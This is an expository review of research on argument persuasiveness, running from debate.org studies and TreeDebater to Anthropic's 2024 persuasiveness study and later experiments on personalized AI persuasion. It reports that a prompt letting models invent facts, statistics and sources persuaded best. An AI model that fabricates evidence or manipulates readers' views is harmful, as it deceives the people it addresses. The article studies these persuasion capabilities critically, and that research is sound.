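In *Exploring Discourse Structures for Argument Impact Classification*, Liu, Ou and colleagues (2021) looked at how each claim relates to the one before it, using software to label relations such as reason, contrast, restatement and example. A simple neural network given only the sequence of relations predicted impact about as well as a similar network given the text.

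Liu and colleagues' full model reached an F1 of 58.36, compared with 55.98 for the 2019 BERT model. It still scored 57.29 without the relation labels, so most of the improvement came from other changes. They also suggest that giving examples is a smart way to convince people, because examples had the strongest association with high impact. But their software found only 99 examples among more than 25,000 relations, and it was right only 57.57% of the time on its own test data.

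These scores show how much context helped the models of 2019 to 2021. They are now mainly of historical interest because current language models are far more capable.

Newer models can still depend on how a discussion is presented. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) tested Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, on ranking arguments by strength. Its rankings generally got worse when the researchers shuffled the arguments, even though the links of support and attack between them didn't change. The correct ranking came from a formal theory of argument strength, so the result doesn't show whether human readers would react the same way.

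Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, also used the Kialo votes to train two small language models for an AI debater, one to score supporting claims and one to score rebuttals. The models predicted the impact rating with 67% and 72% accuracy. These figures aren't comparable with the F1 scores above. Always answering "impactful" would be right for 58% of the claims in the 2019 data.

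The debating system, TreeDebater, uses the impact scores to plan ahead. It takes an argument's score and subtracts a discounted score for the opponent's best reply, which depends on the best answer to that reply. In full debates against another AI system, with both running on the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash, 46% of audience votes shifted towards TreeDebater's side and 13% towards its opponent's. With DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 40% and 30%. TreeDebater also searched for evidence, tracked the debate and revised its speeches using simulated feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much the impact scores contributed.

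Wang and colleagues noticed that audiences seemed to rely more on their own beliefs about the topic when both systems argued reasonably well. In four of the seven topics debated with DeepSeek-V3, the same side won both debates, whichever system argued for it. This fits Durmus's findings on prior beliefs, but the evidence is weak because, with only two debates per topic, the same side would win both about half the time if the results were random.

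## From online debates to persuasion by language models

In her doctoral research, Durmus predicted how readers respond to arguments written by other people. In the last chapter of her dissertation, she proposed building systems that write arguments for a particular reader. Three years later, at the AI company Anthropic, she led a study of how persuasive language models are, but it did not test arguments tailored to individual readers. Other researchers have since tested tailoring, and the largest experiment found that it helps only a little.

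### The proposal for personalized arguments

Durmus thought personalized systems could make persuasion more effective and serve the public good. Her example was a 2019 dialogue system for persuading people to donate to charity. She also suggested such systems could help people make better-informed decisions by showing them a wider range of viewpoints.

A system that presents viewpoints succeeds if the reader decides well, whatever they decide, but a fundraising system succeeds only if the reader donates. Durmus recognized that people could use this research in "ethically less acceptable" ways. She wrote that even well-meant systems should tell users what they are and require their consent.

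### What the 2024 study measured

In April 2024, Durmus and five colleagues at Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. They chose 28 topics, such as online content moderation and the ethics of space exploration, on which they expected few people to have firm views. Each topic had a supporting and an opposing claim, for a total of 56.

Three people wrote an argument of about 250 words for each claim, and the most persuasive author earned a bonus. Five of Anthropic's Claude models wrote arguments of similar length for the same claims, using four prompts:

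- Make a compelling case to someone who is undecided, skeptical or opposed.
- Write as an expert persuader, mixing appeals to emotion, logic and credibility.
- Use convincing logical reasoning.
- Be as convincing as possible, with freedom to invent facts, statistics and sources.

Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and then rated the claim again. Three people read each argument, and its score was their average change:

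$$\text{persuasiveness} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}(\text{after}_i - \text{before}_i)$$

If one reader moved from 3 to 5 and the other two didn't move, the argument scored 0.67. The researchers averaged these scores for each model across all four prompts. 3,832 people took part.

The human-written arguments scored highest, but their lead over those by Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, was not statistically significant. Newer generations of Claude scored higher than older ones among both the small and the large models. The prompt that let models make things up did best overall. Rhetorical and emotional language worked less well than logic and evidence.

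The study found no significant difference, but it could easily have missed a modest one, because most readers moved by one point or not at all and each argument had only three readers. Averaging over four prompts also gives a model a lower score than its best prompt would, and someone determined to persuade would use the best prompt.

As a control, the team had Claude 2 argue against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. The average change in readers' views was close to zero, so they weren't just moving towards whatever they read. But the researchers acknowledge that some people may have overstated how much their views changed in order to appear persuadable. The control doesn't rule this out, because people have less reason to do that for an indisputable fact than for a policy question with no settled answer.

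### How the two designs differ

| | Debate.org studies | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of text | Voters chose debates | Researchers chose the claim and argument |
| What people read | Both sides, usually over several rounds | One argument for one side |
| Author's profile | Available to voters | Not part of the experiment |
| Position recorded | PRO, CON or tie, with "before" and "after" on one ballot | A rating from 1 to 7 before reading and another after |
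| Topics | Any, including abortion and religion | 28 less polarized issues |
| Reader traits in the analysis | Ideology, demographics and answers on the big issues | Starting position |

The 2024 design avoids several problems with the debate.org data. Readers didn't have to remember their earlier position or choose what to read, and the seven-point scale can show smaller shifts of opinion.

The later study can't answer the dissertation's main question. Durmus and her colleagues say that persuasiveness depends on a reader's prior beliefs, values and personality, but their scores average over readers. An argument that moves everyone by half a point gets the same score as one that moves half the readers by a full point and the rest not at all. Their only breakdown by audience shows how far people moved from each starting position. They also chose less polarized topics, which makes the effect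 of strong beliefs harder to see.

### Evidence of a link between the projects

The projects share a lead researcher but have few other documented links. On her website, Durmus lists persuasion among the "policy-relevant evaluations" she works on, along with election integrity, political bias and misinformation. Her selected publications there include the 2024 study but none of the debate.org papers. In the main text of the 2024 study, the Anthropic team describes its work as closest to two earlier studies of GPT-3 and doesn't mention the Cornell research.

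The clearest link between Durmus's research on online debates and her work on language models is *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field that she co-wrote. It cites her Cornell papers as evidence that prior beliefs influence persuasion, and her Anthropic study as evidence that language models can rival people at it. The survey treats both as part of the same field but does not describe one as the origin of the other.

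Durmus's research on debate.org may have led her to avoid polarized topics, but the connection is uncertain. The Anthropic team's stated reason, that people are easier to persuade when their views are less established, is consistent with that influence. But the idea is much older than her research, and Lukin and colleagues had already measured opinions before and after reading in 2017. Durmus also worked on other subjects between the two projects. The publications she lists from her postdoctoral research at Stanford, from 2021 to 2023, are mainly about evaluating generated text and about stereotypes in AI models.

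### Can a model predict who will be convinced?

Persuasion experiments need new participants for every new model, so researchers have tried using language models to judge persuasiveness. The Anthropic team found that the models' scores did not correlate well with those of human readers.

Rescala and colleagues tested four models on Durmus's debate.org corpus. The models first read 833 political debates and chose the side with the more convincing arguments. They then used voters' demographic details to predict which side each voter agreed with before and after the debate, for 751 votes on abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

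| Prediction | Human comparison | GPT-4 | Models combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| More convincing side | 60.69% | 60.50% | 61.94% |
| Voter's position before | 39.32% | 42.82% | 45.91% |
| Voter's position after | 39.86% | 44.38% | 46.86% |

In the first row, the human figure is how often a single voter agreed with the majority. In the other two rows, it is the accuracy of paid online workers who did the same task as the models. GPT-4 matched people on all three tasks, but neither GPT-4 nor people did well at predicting individual voters.

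Rescala and colleagues' conventional model, trained on other voters' profiles, predicted positions before the debate more accurately than the language models did. The paper reports its accuracy as 55.34% in the results table and 58.25% in the text, but even the lower figure beats the language models. Voters' profiles therefore contained useful information that the language models didn't extract. Adding the big-issue answers to GPT-4's prompt lowered its accuracy from 42.70% to 42.46%, but raised it from 43.30% to 45.03% when GPT-4 also had to explain its reasoning.

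Rescala and colleagues treat the third task as an indication of whether a model could target political messages at individuals. The indication is weak, because a voter who agreed with PRO before the debate will often still agree afterwards, and a model can predict that without knowing which arguments would change the voter's mind.

The models in this study date from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. Bozdag and colleagues later tested language models on the arguments from Durmus's 2024 study and report that the models ranked them with only about 55% accuracy. Only three people scored each argument, so chance could account for many of the rankings the models had to reproduce, which may partly explain the low accuracy.

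### Does knowing the reader help a model persuade?

Two of Rescala's co-authors, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West, also worked on an experiment that tested this directly. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal information about the participant, which included gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation, according to Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are*.

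With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds that a participant would agree with it more after the debate by 81.2%, compared with a human opponent who had no such information. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If GPT-4 and the human were equally persuasive, each would come out ahead half the time, which is odds of 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives

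$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} = 64.4\%$$

GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of the comparisons that weren't tied. Gizmodo reported this as GPT-4 being "64.4% more persuasive", which is a different claim.

Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal information isolates the effect of personalization. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reports that GPT-4's odds relative to human opponents were 81.7% higher with the information and 21.3% higher without it. The ratio of 1.817 to 1.213 implies that personal information raised GPT-4's odds by about 50%. The 21.3% increase was not statistically significant, but that alone doesn't show that personalization made a difference. Human debaters did not become significantly more persuasive when they had the same information.

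*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalization. In December 2025, however, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the publication of a much larger experiment.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK, across 707 political issues. They tried three kinds of personalization. The simplest gave the model a participant's opinion on the issue and their written reasons for it. The other two also used nine demographic and political details, either to train the model or to train a second model that selected the most persuasive replies.

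On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point. Other changes had larger effects:

| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personalization | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Selecting replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
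| A newer version of GPT-4o, instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The results of the two experiments may be closer than they seem. Salvi and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the increase in the odds runs from 26.0% to 160.7%, so the true effect could be much smaller than their estimate. Their participants also had structured debates, while Hackenburg and colleagues studied open conversations. But Hackenburg and colleagues' larger experiment gives a far more precise estimate and directly compares personalized with non-personalized AI, so it is the better guide to how much personalization adds.

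### Why traits can predict a response but not help change it

On debate.org, shared ideology was a strong predictor of the points that voters gave in political debates. It may seem to follow that a model that knows a reader's ideology should be much more persuasive, but prediction and persuasion depend on different things. Suppose that reader $i$ gives a claim the rating $y_{im}$ after reading message $m$:

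$$y_{im} = a_i + b_m + c_{im}$$

Here $a_i$ is the rating the reader would have given anyway, $b_m$ is the message's average effect, and $c_{im}$ is how much better or worse the message works on this reader than on others. A trait can predict ratings very well because it is related to $a_i$, but it helps a persuader choose between messages only if it is related to $c_{im}$.

In this invented example, half the readers are conservative and half are liberal. The numbers are their average support for a claim, from 0 to 100:

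| Readers | No message | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 70 | 79 | 78 |
| Liberals | 30 | 38 | 39 |

Ideology is very useful for predicting support, since the two groups start 40 points apart. But personalizing the message by ideology adds only half a point, because sending message A to everyone raises support by 8.5 points on average and giving each group its better message raises it by 9.

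Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their small effect as a sign that different people respond to the same message in broadly similar ways. Another possibility is that people do respond differently, but the models couldn't identify the best message for each person from the information available.

Personalizing a message can lose its benefit if the guess about the reader is wrong. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of charity appeals. Personalized messages raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other, and messages personalized for the wrong kind of reader did worse than generic ones in both.

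Prior beliefs still affect how much people's views change. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. Some of this difference arises because opponents have more room to move on the scale, but disagreement didn't prevent persuasion.

### How the 2024 findings stand now

Language models are now considerably more persuasive than ordinary writers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared people with several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in text conversations. The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 percentage points more than randomly chosen online workers, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters. Their advantage was significant in 45 of the 49 audience groups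 examined.

Much of this advantage came from writing more. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. In the 2024 study, people and models all wrote about 250 words, so the models could not benefit from writing more. But length doesn't explain everything, because even the limited AI matched debaters who had about twice the effect of ordinary online workers (9.7 points against 4.7), whereas Claude 3 Opus had only matched ordinary writers.

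Hackenburg and Tappin's 2025 experiments only partly support the 2024 finding that newer and larger models are more persuasive. Larger models were more persuasive when all the models had received the same additional training. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, size had no reliable effect, and the newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than models thought to be much larger. The improvement between Claude generations may therefore have come from better training as much as from size.

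The prompt that allowed invention may have succeeded for another reason. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information and found no significant gain in persuasion. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points. But in the 2026 experiments, the number of checkable claims strongly predicted persuasion. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with it. Durmus's prompt asked for facts, statistics and sources, so it may have worked because the arguments contained more of them, true or not.

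Durmus and her colleagues didn't measure whether the changes in opinion lasted. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.
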